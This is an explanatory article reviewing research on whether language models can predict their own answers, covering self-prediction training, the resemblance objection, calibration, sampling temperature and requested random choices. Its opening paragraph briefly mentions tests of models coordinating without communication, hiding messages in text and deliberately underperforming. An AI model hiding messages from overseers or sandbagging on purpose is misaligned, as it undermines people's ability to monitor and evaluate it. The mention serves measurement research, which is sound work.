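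Other tests gave similar results. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting whether it would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?" rose from 50.9% to 54.3% after self-prediction training that did not specifically cover that question. Llama's 74.5% came from training on the question itself. The researchers also tried tasks in which copies of a model must coordinate without communicating, hide messages in text, or deliberately underperform, and found no clear improvement. The models seem to have learned a fairly narrow skill of predicting simple features of short answers.

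### How much of the early failure was refusal

The untrained models refused to answer about half the time, and these refusals counted as wrong. The trained models attempted nearly every question, so some of the improvement comes from refusing less often.

Refusals could explain a large part of the rise. If GPT-4o had refused exactly half of the questions before training, its 32.6% would mean that it was right on about 65% of the questions it attempted, which is higher than its 49.4% after training. This calculation is only an illustration, because the half is a rough figure for the untrained models together, and a model may attempt the easier questions more often. But it shows that the rise from 32.6% to 49.4% is not a measure of how much GPT-4o learned about itself.

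The scores for individual properties also suggest that the models often refused to answer. Before training, GPT-3.5 was right only 38.7% of the time about whether its choice would fit a described attitude. This is a yes-or-no question, so always giving the more common reply would score at least 50%. GPT-4o scored 40.4% on whether its number would be even. Frequent refusals are a simpler explanation for such scores than systematic errors, though either could produce them. GPT-3.5 scored 3.5% on predicting the first word of its answer, which also looks more like a failure to do the task than a lack of information.

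Refusals also weaken one of the paper's arguments. Binder and colleagues consider whether a model might predict itself better after training because it had already memorised facts about itself. They argue against this because the models predicted themselves poorly before training. But a model that declines to answer may still have the information, so a low score before training is weak evidence that it lacked it.

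Binder has acknowledged that getting the models to attempt the task in the right format is a big confounder when comparing them before and after training. This confounder doesn't affect the comparison between trained models much, because they all complied with most requests. For the same reason, refusals explain little of the 50.6 points by which the trained GPT-4o fell short of a perfect score.

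### Knowing the word but not the letter

A model may work out its answer correctly and still get the property wrong. Tokens often contain several letters, so a model that has settled on "Togo" must also recall its spelling. Binder has said that models were much more accurate at reproducing their whole answer than at stating a property of it, and that GPT-3.5 in particular could reproduce its answers fairly well but struggled to extract properties. He gave no figures, but the paper's breakdown of accuracy after training is consistent with what he said. The breakdown's figures for GPT-4o differ by a point or two from those in the earlier table.

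| Model | First word | First character | Second character | Third character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.6% | 58.4% | 49.3% | 38.7% |
| Llama 70B | 67.3% | 63.7% | 47.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 41.9% | 32.4% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4 | 41.6% | 62.1% | 57.6% | 48.4% |

The first word of an answer determines its first character and nearly always its second, so a model that worked out the word and spelled it correctly would score at least as well on those characters as on the word. GPT-4o scored 12 points lower on the second character than on the first word, GPT-3.5 13 points lower and Llama 20. These gaps suggest that the models could often predict the right word but couldn't then identify its second character. The comparison is approximate because the word and character averages may cover different mixtures of prompts.

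GPT-4 is an exception, scoring much higher on the first two characters than on the first word. A model can get the letter right while expecting the wrong word, but Binder and colleagues don't explain why only GPT-4 shows this pattern. They say scores generally fall from the first character to the third because later parts of the answer are harder to simulate.

Spelling errors can't easily explain a model's advantage over outsiders, because GPT-4o also had to extract letters when predicting Llama, and on its own answers it was about as good at this as Llama was. Such errors do lower both predictors' scores, so a model's absolute accuracy is a poor measure of its self-knowledge. For example, a model may correctly expect to say "Togo" but be marked wrong because it reports the wrong letter.

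### How little sampling can explain

For short answers, the variation that remains at temperature zero probably lowers the maximum possible score by only a few points. If that maximum were 95%, the variation would account for 5 of the 50.6 points that the trained GPT-4o missed, or about a tenth.

Under a much more pessimistic assumption, a quarter of GPT-4o's answers would differ from its usual answer, roughly the rate measured for the smaller gpt-4o-mini, and every such difference would also change the property. The highest possible score would then be 75%, and about half of the missing points would still have another cause. The true share with another cause is almost certainly larger, because two different outputs often have the same second letter or express the same choice.

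The models' own scores also limit how much of their error sampling can explain. On average, no predictor can beat the sampling ceiling. GPT-4o scored 92.3% when predicting whether its option would fall within a named set, so the ceiling there was at least about 92%, and the multiple-choice answers can't have varied much. It scored 61.6% on first words, so the ceiling there was at least about that high. The ceiling for the second character can hardly be lower, since the word nearly always determines the character, but GPT-4o scored 49.3% on it. If the two scores cover the same prompts, at least 12 points of its shortfall from 100% on the second character came from something other than sampling, and for Llama the figure is at least 20 points.

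Binder and colleagues don't report a ceiling for each prompt, so nobody can calculate the exact share from the paper. They think the models fail because they find it hard to simulate the answer and then find a property of it without writing anything down. Near ties may be another large source of error, since many animals could follow "sheep, lion, cow".

The researchers could roughly identify the near ties from the repeated answers they collected to test calibration, but they don't report whether the models predicted themselves better on prompts with one dominant answer. If accuracy were high on those prompts and low on the rest, much of the error would come from near ties between likely answers. If accuracy were low on both, the models would be failing to predict their own behaviour even where it was nearly certain.

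## Whether the advantage shows self-knowledge or resemblance

Llama predicted its own answers about 17 points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, even after GPT-4o had trained on thousands of those answers. Binder and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. Critics object that Llama could have this advantage without knowing anything about itself, because the hypothetical question contains the original question, and no other model answers questions as much like Llama as Llama does.

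### The resemblance objection

A model asked for the second character of "your response" to the animal prompt could ignore the hypothetical wording and treat the question as "What is the second letter of the next animal in this list?" It would usually pick the same animal as before and output the right letter, without using any information about what kind of model it is. If GPT-4o did the same, it would pick the animal it favours, which is often not the one Llama favours.

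Some made-up figures show how large a gap this could produce. Suppose a model's answer to the reworded question matches its original answer 80% of the time, a second model's answer matches that original answer 53% of the time, and both models extract the right letter 60% of the time. Ignoring lucky guesses, the first model would predict its own answer correctly 48% of the time, and the second would predict the first model's answer correctly 32% of the time. These are close to the real scores for Llama and GPT-4o.

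In an online discussion of the paper, one reader made the point with an analogy from statistics. If you split a dataset at random into two halves and fit both a linear regression (a straight line) and a logistic regression (an S-shaped curve) to each half, the two lines may well agree more closely than either agrees with a curve. One line is then the best predictor of the other, but this doesn't mean that linear regression can introspect.

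The researchers replied that the model still has to compute the property, so repeating its answer would fail. The critics accepted that this takes an extra step but doubted that the step has anything to do with introspection. Models also take two steps when they name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton".

The researchers distinguished the two cases because any capable model can work out who the president's mother was from public facts, whereas GPT-4o couldn't work out Llama's answers even from thousands of examples. They also pointed out that the advantage isn't automatic. Without special training, GPT-3.5 predicted its own answers less accurately than Llama predicted them, and GPT-4 predicted its own answers only slightly better than other models predicted them. The critics explained this by saying that training teaches a model to ignore the hypothetical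 wording that had confused it. The untrained models also refused often, which makes their results hard to compare.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as introspection. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by self-simulation, in which it internally computes its answer and then identifies the requested property of that answer. The critics describe almost the same computation but don't think it deserves to be called introspection. Binder responded that people also learn about their own values by imagining what they would do, for example in a trolley problem. A model that correctly reports that it would choose the wealth-seeking option has reported something true about itself, whatever computation produced the report.

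Researchers can test this objection. If Llama's advantage comes from resemblance, a second model that resembles Llama almost perfectly should predict Llama's answers almost as well as Llama does.

### Comparing a model with its near twins

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared 21 open-weight models of very different sizes from four families. None had been trained in self-prediction. Some were versions of the same OLMo model that differed only in the random seed used for training.

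The researchers measured in two ways how strongly each model prefers one sentence over another that differs in a single feature, where one of the two is ungrammatical, as in "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The direct measure is the difference between the log probabilities the model gives the two sentences. For the prompted measure, the researchers asked the model a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the log probabilities of the replies "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the sentences. Both measures use the model's probabilities directly, so random sampling can't affect the result.

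Song and colleagues then calculated how well the prompted preferences of each model A correlated with the direct preferences of each model B, including the cases where A and B were the same model. In simplified form, their analysis fits this equation:

$$r(\text{prompted}_A, \text{direct}_B) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{similarity}(A,B) + \beta_2\,[A=B]$$

Similarity is the correlation between the two models' direct preferences. The last bracket equals 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. If models have privileged access, β₂ should be positive, because a model's replies should match its own probabilities better than similarity alone would predict.

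The researchers analysed 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. A model's replies generally matched another model's probabilities better when the two were more similar. But after accounting for similarity, the researchers found no extra advantage when they compared a model's replies with its own probabilities. Correlations for pairs of unrelated models were about 0.05 higher than expected from the same-model results, while near twins did not differ significantly from a model paired with itself.

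A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random sequences of words, which have no correct continuation, so two models could not agree on these simply because both were right.

If these findings are sound, a model's advantage over a very different model is not enough to show privileged access. Song and colleagues make this criticism of Binder and colleagues, whose comparison included no nearly identical models and did not control for how similar the models were.

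But the study is weaker evidence that models lack privileged access altogether. Even within a single model, the correlation between the two grammar measures never exceeded 0.25, so the replies carried little information about any model's probabilities, and a small advantage would be hard to detect. The questions were also about English rather than the model, so a model may give one sentence a higher probability and correctly reply that the other is better English without misreporting anything about itself. Song and colleagues accept that another setting, such as larger commercial models, might produce a positive result. A more direct test would be to give near twins the self-prediction training that Binder and colleagues used and check whether each twin still predicted itself best.

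### Changing the model's behaviour

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions would follow a change in its behaviour. After training GPT-4o to predict itself, they trained it further on 1,000 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts. This further training contained no hypothetical questions, and it changed GPT-4o's answers even to prompts outside the training set. In the paper's example, GPT-4o continued a list of countries with "Somalia" before the further training and with "China" after it. If the retrained model predicts that the second character of its answer will be "h", it is predicting its new behaviour rather than its old behaviour, which would give "o".

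On prompts where the answer had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. GPT-4 gave similar results, and GPT-3.5 gave weaker ones.

If the result is sound, GPT-4o was not just repeating facts about itself that it had memorised in the earlier training, since those facts would have favoured the old answers. But the result does not settle the dispute about resemblance. A model that treats the hypothetical question as a rewording of the original would also change its predictions, because the retraining altered the computation behind both. Many predictions also matched neither the old behaviour nor the new. Their share was about 43% if the property changed on every prompt, so that no prediction could match both. Some of these failures may come from near ties, since the prompts whose answers changed after only 1,000 examples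 were probably those where no answer was much more likely than the others.

Self-prediction training could also raise a model's score by making its answers less varied. For example, a model might start naming the same few animals for every prompt, which would raise the most-common-answer baseline although the model had learned nothing about itself. A standard measure of variety is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

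Here p(v) is the share of answers, across all prompts, that have the value v. An even split between two letters has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 split has 0.47 bits. Binder and colleagues resampled the prompts so that the trained and untrained models' answers had similar entropy, and their results held. This correction matters most for comparisons before and after training. It matters less when Llama and GPT-4o both predict the trained Llama, because less varied answers make the task easier for both.

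### Avoiding an answer it cannot see

In the tests so far, a model can do well by answering the original question again and reading off a property of the new answer. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a task, the "Second Chance Game", in which repeating the earlier answer counts as a failure. A model first answers a set of questions. In a new conversation, it sees one of them again, with a message that its earlier answer was wrong and an instruction to choose a different one. The message may be false, and it doesn't reveal the earlier answer. A model that could perfectly anticipate its earlier answer would change it every time.

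Counting changes alone would overstate success, because some answers would change anyway. Suppose a model chooses option A 70% of the time and option B 30% of the time at temperature 1. Two independent draws will differ 42% of the time, even if the model doesn't try to avoid its first answer. Ackerman removes most of this randomness by using temperature zero or taking the model's most probable or most frequent answer. But a change in the wording can still change the answer when two options are almost equally likely.

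He therefore also runs a neutral version, in which the message says "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." The changes in this version show how often the answer would differ without any instruction to avoid the earlier one. If g is the share of answers that change in the game and n is the share that change in the neutral version, the score is

$$\text{normalised lift} = \frac{g-n}{1-n}$$

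If a model changes 60% of its answers in the game and 42% in the neutral version, it gains 18 of a possible 58 points, a score of 31%. Without the neutral version, the model would seem to have avoided its earlier answer on most questions.

A model could also change its answer without anticipating the earlier one. Choosing at random among four options, for example, would change the answer 75% of the time. Ackerman therefore checks which option the model switches to. A model that is avoiding its first choice should pick the option it previously ranked second more often than chance, while a model choosing at random or picking implausible options should not. He also checks whether the probabilities have become more evenly spread across the options, which would suggest that the message had only made the model's choices noisier.

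Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed these checks on both sets of multiple-choice questions, one on science and one on general facts. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 also changed their answers more than in the neutral version and tended to move to their second choice. But their probabilities became more spread out, so added noise might explain their results. The effects were modest. All 17 models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

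If the results are sound, these three models can use the answer they would have given to do something other than repeat it, which is more than the resemblance objection allows for. But this doesn't show privileged access, since no other model tried to avoid the same answers. There is also a simpler explanation. A model that is told its earlier answer was wrong could pick the second-best-looking option, relying only on the general assumption that models usually choose what looks best.

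Ackerman also found that models changed their answers more often when they had been less certain, which he describes as the opposite of what one would expect from people. This could be because a small change is enough to switch the answer when two options are nearly tied.

### Comparing explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested privileged access through the explanations models give for their answers. In one task, a model reads a short description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first model will say about a similar patient who differs in one or two features. The predictor guesses once without the explanation and once with it.

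The researchers measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%, because it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error. Across 18 models, average gains from explanations ranged from 11% to 37%.

Any sensible explanation might help the predictor, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gains for the top three models in each family. (Some differences don't match the other columns exactly because of rounding.)

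| Family being predicted | Its own explanations | Another family's explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, models' own explanations were more useful than those from another family, even when the other explanations came from stronger models. If this result is sound, a model's explanation contains some information about its behaviour that a different model can't supply from the question and answer alone. But the other family's explanations produced a gain about 90% as large, so most of the useful information was not specific to the model. For most families, the extra information could also come from reasoning that the model had written out before answering. Gemma 3, which doesn't write out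 such reasoning, had the smallest advantage, though it was still statistically significant.

The resemblance objection applies here too. The substitute explanations came only from models in other families, which may weigh age or cholesterol differently, so the experiment doesn't show whether an explanation from a very similar model would have worked just as well.

Mayne and colleagues also estimated how much of the error came from randomness in the models' answers. They asked two models the same questions repeatedly and calculated the gain for an ideal predictor that always names the most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, the ideal gain was 77.8% and the actual gain was 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounted for about a third of the shortfall from 100% for Qwen and about a seventh for Gemma. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because estimates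 from repeated answers tend to overstate what an ideal predictor could achieve.

Other work from 2026 found no advantage for a model over outsiders. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained models on questions about behaviour and found that they did not do consistently better on their own behaviour than on that of other models. The general ability of the model answering the questions mattered at least as much as whose behaviour they were about. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted themselves no better with a record of their own past behaviour than with another model's record.

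Models can also get better at predicting themselves without this showing that they have privileged access. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to say whether a change to a prompt would change their behaviour. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it only if the rate moved by at most 15, so that chance differences between samples would not decide the correct reply. The trained models improved on new cases, including prompts from a different source. Karvonen and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that the models do this by introspection.

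### Modelling oneself and monitoring oneself

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic partly agrees with both sides. He concludes from the work of Binder and Song that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, because each has access to its own learned abstractions. On this view, resemblance is the source of the privileged access, not an alternative to it. Llama can predict its own answer using the concepts and associations it learned in training, while GPT-4o has to predict Llama's answer using the ones GPT-4o learned.

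But Lindsey calls this self-modelling or self-simulation, not monitoring, and keeps "introspection" for reports about internal states. Such a report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. This dependence must be internal, so a model that infers its state by reading its own earlier output doesn't qualify. The model must also internally represent that it is in that state, not just turn the state into words.

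Lindsey illustrates the last condition with a model that researchers have stimulated to say "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because that word has become more probable. The statement is true, but the model need not have registered anything about its state before saying the word. A model could correctly predict the second letter of its answer in a similar way, by computing "Togo" and extracting the "o" without representing "Togo" as the answer it would give.

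*Can LLMs Introspect?* makes a similar distinction. It accepts that Binder and colleagues' models had privileged access but finds no evidence of what it calls second-order computation, in which a model represents something about its own representations. The paper points out that a network uses its internal states for every task, including tasks nobody calls introspection, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

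They also show that some other tests of introspection don't even establish privileged access. In one, a model sees example sentences with labels that researchers calculated from its internal states, and must label new sentences. Simple classifiers that saw only the input, before the network had processed it, did as well as the models. In a related version, the researchers scrambled the labels that define which internal pattern the model must report, so the pattern no longer matched the sentences' meaning. The models' accuracy then fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

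Lindsey's own evidence of monitoring comes from inserting a concept into a model's internal activity and asking the model whether it notices anything. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. *Can LLMs Introspect?* added a control in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was inserted into its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an insertion here too, so they may only have been detecting that something was unusual. The test could not be repeated on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

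Higher self-prediction accuracy wouldn't settle whether a model monitors itself, because self-simulation could produce the same scores. Researchers would have to look inside the network. Binder and colleagues describe a model asked to predict the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", and suggest that the network might first compute "Fuji" and then extract "u". With an open-weight model such as Llama, researchers could check whether "Fuji" appears internally before "u". If it does, that would support self-simulation, but they would still need to determine whether the network represents "Fuji" as its own answer or only as a likely next word.

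## Predicting the probabilities of its own answers

In the animal example, even the best prediction of a single answer will be wrong 30% of the time. If the model instead predicts the probabilities, 70% for "a" and 30% for "e", it can be completely right, and a researcher can check this by running the prompt many times.

A common score for probability predictions shows how this separates luck from self-knowledge. Suppose a model gives "a" a probability of p when the true probability is q. The researcher draws one answer, sets x to 1 if the second letter is "a" and to 0 otherwise, and squares the difference between p and x. On average, the result is

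$$E[(p-x)^2] = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term comes from the random draw, so better self-knowledge cannot reduce it. The second comes from the model misjudging its odds. When q is 70%, the first term is 0.21. Predicting 70% adds nothing to this, while predicting 90% adds 0.04. On a single draw, though, the 90% prediction scores better whenever the letter is "a", which happens 70% of the time. With repeated draws, the researcher can estimate q and compare p with it directly.

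### The calibration experiment

Binder and colleagues made this comparison with 20 answers and 20 predictions for each of 1,000 prompts, all at temperature 1. If a model predicted "a" in 14 of its 20 replies to the hypothetical question, the researchers counted this as a prediction of 70%, although the model never stated a percentage itself.

Always predicting "a" gives the highest accuracy in the animal example, but when the task is to predict probabilities, it is off by 30 percentage points.

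The researchers measure calibration by the mean absolute deviation, which they calculate in four steps:

1. For each prompt, they add up the shares of all answers with the same property value. "Cat" and "bat" both count towards "a".
2. They sort these measured probabilities, from all the prompts, into equal-sized bins, so that values with similar probabilities fall together.
3. In each bin, they average the measured probabilities and, separately, the probabilities that the model's predictions gave to the same values.
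4. They take the absolute difference between the two averages in each bin and average these differences over all the bins.

The table shows the calculation with made-up figures and only three bins. The mean absolute deviation is the average of the last column, which is 8 points.

| Bin | Average measured probability | Average predicted probability | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 20% | 8 |
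| Middle | 48% | 45% | 3 |
| High | 88% | 75% | 13 |

Self-prediction training reduced Llama 70B's deviation for the second letter of the next animal from 23.0 to 8.7. Cross-prediction training, in which Llama and GPT-4o each learned to predict the other, reduced it only to 21.3. The untrained models often refused to predict, which may account for part of the 23.0, so comparing 8.7 with 21.3 is more informative.

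Llama's sampled predictions had roughly the right spread, and both Llama and GPT-4o were also well calibrated on their second and third most likely answers. This is surprising because the training examples came from answers at temperature zero. For a prompt that produces "cat" 60% of the time, the example records only "a" and contains nothing about "bear". A model that had learned to give exactly the training reply would predict "a" every time. Calibration is also a more demanding test for letters than for a yes-or-no property, where the probability of one value fixes the other, because the remaining probability can be divided among letters in many ways.

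Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally simulates the whole distribution of its answers. The resemblance objection leads to a similar explanation that doesn't require self-knowledge. If the model treats the hypothetical question as a request for the second letter of the next animal, its uncertainty about the animal carries over to the letter, so sampling its predictions reproduces the spread of its answers.

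The model might also be unsure which answer it would give at temperature zero. If "cat" and "bear" are nearly tied, a model that can't tell which is more likely may divide its predictions between "a" and "e", which would make it look as if it knew the split was even. Under any of these explanations, the model could be well calibrated without being able to report that its odds are 70%.

The advantage also varied by property. GPT-4o was better calibrated after self-prediction training than after cross-prediction training on all four properties. Llama had a clear advantage on the first word and the second letter, but not on whether its choice would fit a described attitude or fall within a named set of options. Llama predicted the last two properties most accurately after training, so they may depend on patterns that another model can learn from examples.

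The deviation can be low even when the predicted odds are wrong for individual prompts, because errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose two prompts each produce "a" 70% of the time, and the model predicts 100% for one and 40% for the other. The average prediction is 70%, so the two prompts together show no deviation even though both predictions are 30 points off. Llama's 8.7 therefore means its predictions were about right on average for answers of similar probability. Taking the difference for each prompt before averaging would show whether they were also right individually, but it would require more samples.

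### What twenty answers can show

With n answers, the standard error of a measured probability is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

For a 70/30 split measured from 20 answers, the standard error is about 10 points. The researchers also estimate the model's predicted odds from 20 samples, so the standard error of the difference between the two is about 14 points. A 20-point gap on one prompt could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error of the measured split to 5 points would take 84 answers, and reducing it to 2 points would take 525.

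Averaging over the prompts in a bin greatly reduces the error from sampling only 20 answers per prompt. If a bin contains 100 prompts like this one, the standard error of the difference between its two averages is about 1.4 points. The experiment can detect a general tendency to overstate or understate the probabilities, but it can't show whether a model's prediction is accurate on a particular prompt.

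Sorting prompts by measured probability also creates a small bias. If all 20 answers have the letter "a", the true probability of "a" may still be below 100%. Suppose the true probabilities for a two-valued property are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Among prompts where all 20 answers are "a", the true probability then averages about 95%, so a model that predicted its odds perfectly would appear to be about 5 points too low. Across all possible counts, the average discrepancy is 2.4 points. The bias would be larger if most prompts had similar odds.

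Some of Llama's 8.7 may therefore be measurement error. But the same noise affects the cross-trained predictions, so it is unlikely to explain why their deviation was more than twice as large.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reads the probability of each permitted answer directly from open-weight models instead of sampling, which was often unreliable in its experiments. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. If "heads" has a probability of 60%, "tails" has 20%, and the rest goes to other words, the result is 75% heads and 25% tails. This removes the sampling error but hides how often the model would give neither answer.

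### Can a model know its temperature?

Another advantage of counting sampled predictions is that temperature affects the predictions as well as the answers. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of "a" in the animal example is about 80% among the answers and 84% among the predictions, so the two stay close even though the prompt doesn't mention the temperature. Odds that a model states in words don't shift in this way, so "70%" is correct at temperature 1 but 10 points off at 0.5 and 30 points off at zero.

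The software applies the temperature outside the network, so the network's computation for the first token of a reply is the same at every temperature, and the model can't infer the setting from it. Once the software has sampled some text, the model can use any clues in that text to infer the temperature.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature. Given no further explanation, the model usually denied having a sampling temperature and sometimes confused it with body temperature. They then told the model that it had this setting and asked whether it was high or low. At 0.5, the model correctly answered that its temperature was relatively low, citing the consistency of its responses. At 1.5, it again denied having the setting directly and gave no accurate report. These conversations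 were illustrative and did not measure how often the model was right.

Comșa and Shanahan next asked the model to write a short sentence about elephants and judge its own sampling temperature from the sentence. They treat a correct judgement as a minimal case of introspection. They define a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Here, the temperature affects the report through the sentence.

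Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too weak. The team includes all three researchers who wrote the earlier study of models' grammatical judgements. They compare the model to a patient who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else used on them, and correctly reports a fever. The patient has learned something about their own body, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. They say a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

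Two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models wrote sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2, then reported whether the temperature was high or low. The prompts called for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one, or neither, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). The models almost always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They seem to have judged by the sentence's style, which depended mainly on the prompt.

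Song and colleagues then tested whether a model could judge its own temperature better than other models could. They used sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and showed the other models each sentence with a description of its prompt. The models had no advantage in judging themselves. But both kinds of judgement were no more accurate than guessing, and the test could have revealed an advantage only if the models could judge their own temperature at all.

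In principle, a model could judge the temperature of its own text better than another model could, because it could compare each word with the probabilities it gave that word, while the other model would have to rely on different probabilities. Suppose the model's most likely word has a probability of 60% at ten places in a reply, and the reply contains that word each time. At temperature 1, this would happen only 0.6% of the time, so the temperature was probably lower. Nothing in the results suggests that the four models made such a comparison.

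A question that asks a model for percentages should state the sampling temperature. Otherwise, a model with perfect information about its network's probabilities could still give the wrong odds, because the temperature is set outside the network.

### Coin flips and other requested random choices

Coin flips show how far a model's odds can differ from the odds the prompt describes. In experiments by Van Koevering and Kleinberg, Llama 3 always answered "heads" at temperatures up to 1. At temperature 1, Gemma and Llama 3.1 also answered "heads" every time, GPT-3.5 did so 90% of the time, and Qwen 81%. In earlier research, about 80% of people began an imagined series of flips with heads.

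Raising the temperature only slightly reduces a model's preference for one option. At a temperature of 1.5, Llama 3 still answered heads in 97% of its responses, GPT-4 in 80% and Qwen in 74%. Under the temperature formula, a higher temperature brings the probabilities of two unequal options closer together but never makes them equal.

Newer models have the same difficulty. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, told six models to choose one of two letters with a given probability. The models made each choice in a fresh conversation, and Foster varied the letters and their order. Foster tested three open-weight models both with and without written reasoning, and three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) with reasoning.

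The prompt stated the probability of one letter. When it asked for even odds and the open-weight models answered immediately, Qwen3.8 chose that letter 66.5% of the time, Gemma 4 75.2% and Nemotron 3.5 81.0%. Among the commercial models, the figures were 63% for Haiku, 84% for Luna and 51% for Gemini.

When the stated odds were unequal, most models chose the likelier letter every time. After reasoning, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 never chose the less likely letter in 3,840 replies each, although the stated odds implied about 666 such choices. Haiku and Gemini never chose it in 960 replies, and Luna chose it 6 times. Telling a model to choose a letter with 75% probability therefore doesn't make its choice hard to predict.

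*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) describes the same pattern in five earlier models. As the requested probability rises, a model's first choice switches abruptly from one option to the other. When models make several choices in one reply, the later ones seem to compensate for the first, so the totals vary less than they would if the choices were independent.

Foster found a similar effect when he showed models their previous choices. With even odds, five of the six models chose the named letter between 49% and 55% of the time, but did so by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. A prediction of "50%" would have been accurate for the sequence as a whole, but far less accurate for the next choice than predicting a switch.

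Combining results from different versions of a prompt can also make a model's choices look random. Gemini's 51% was an average of 35% when the named letter came first and 67% when it came second. In one version of a game Foster also ran, Gemma 4 chose the first option listed in all 1,440 replies. Since each action came first half the time, its overall choices were evenly split even though none were random. A researcher therefore has to check that predicted and measured odds refer to the same wording before comparing them.

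When Foster gave the models a tool that returned random numbers, their choices came close to the stated odds. Gemma 4 chose the less likely letter 663 times out of 3,840 and Qwen3.8 chose it 667 times, almost exactly as expected. So the same instruction can produce a nearly certain choice without the tool and a random one with it. A model predicting its odds would need to account for whether it had the tool and would use it.

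### Stated odds and sampled odds

A model asked about its coin flips could give the probability that a coin lands heads or the probability that it will answer "heads". *Express Your Doubts* (2025) similarly distinguishes a model's confidence that its answer to a factual question is correct from its probability of giving that answer. A model trained to give its best answer may give the same one nearly every time, even if that answer is only moderately likely to be right. Most research on calibration concerns whether answers are correct, so its results don't show whether models can predict how likely they are to give each answer.

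Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested GPT-4o on several requested distributions. They measured the distance between the requested probabilities q(v) and the observed ones p(v) as

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|$$

For two options, this distance is the gap between the requested and observed probability of either one. In 200 separate flips of a fair coin at temperature 1, the distance was 0.475, meaning GPT-4o chose the same side 97.5% of the time. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write down the probabilities and had a separate program draw from them, the distance was 0.020, which is within the range expected from 200 flips of a fair coin.

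The results for a uniform choice among five numbers were similar. When GPT-4o chose directly, the distance was 0.743, close to the 0.8 it would have scored by always choosing the same number. Its written probabilities reduced the distance to 0.045. In a third version, GPT-4o listed 20 choices in each of ten replies, and the distance was exactly zero. Each number must therefore have appeared 40 times in the 200 choices, which independent random draws would almost never produce.

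GPT-4o's written probabilities differed from the frequencies of its own flips by almost 50 percentage points. The prompt asked it to describe the coin, not to predict its own answers, so the experiment shows a gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it rather than poor self-knowledge. To test self-knowledge directly, a researcher could ask the model how often it would answer "heads" if it received the coin prompt 100 times in separate conversations, then run the prompt and compare the results.

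Such a test would also need predictions from other models. Most of the models Van Koevering and Kleinberg tested strongly favoured heads, so another model could do well by predicting "nearly always heads". Changing the wording, such as by mentioning tails before heads, would make the test stronger because these changes affect models differently.

Naphade and colleagues ask models for the probabilities of their own later choices in ethical dilemmas, but the models make those choices after written reasoning. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a model can describe the range of answers it might give to a question. In the paper's example, which asks about the main city of France, a good description would give Paris a probability of 75% and mention Toulouse and Marseille as alternatives.

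A description is scored against 50 answers drawn from the model at temperature 1. Words are removed from further answers, one at a time, and a second model fills in each missing word twice, once after reading the description and once after reading the 50 answers. If the description contains the same information as the 50 answers, the second model should assign similar probabilities to the possible words in both cases.

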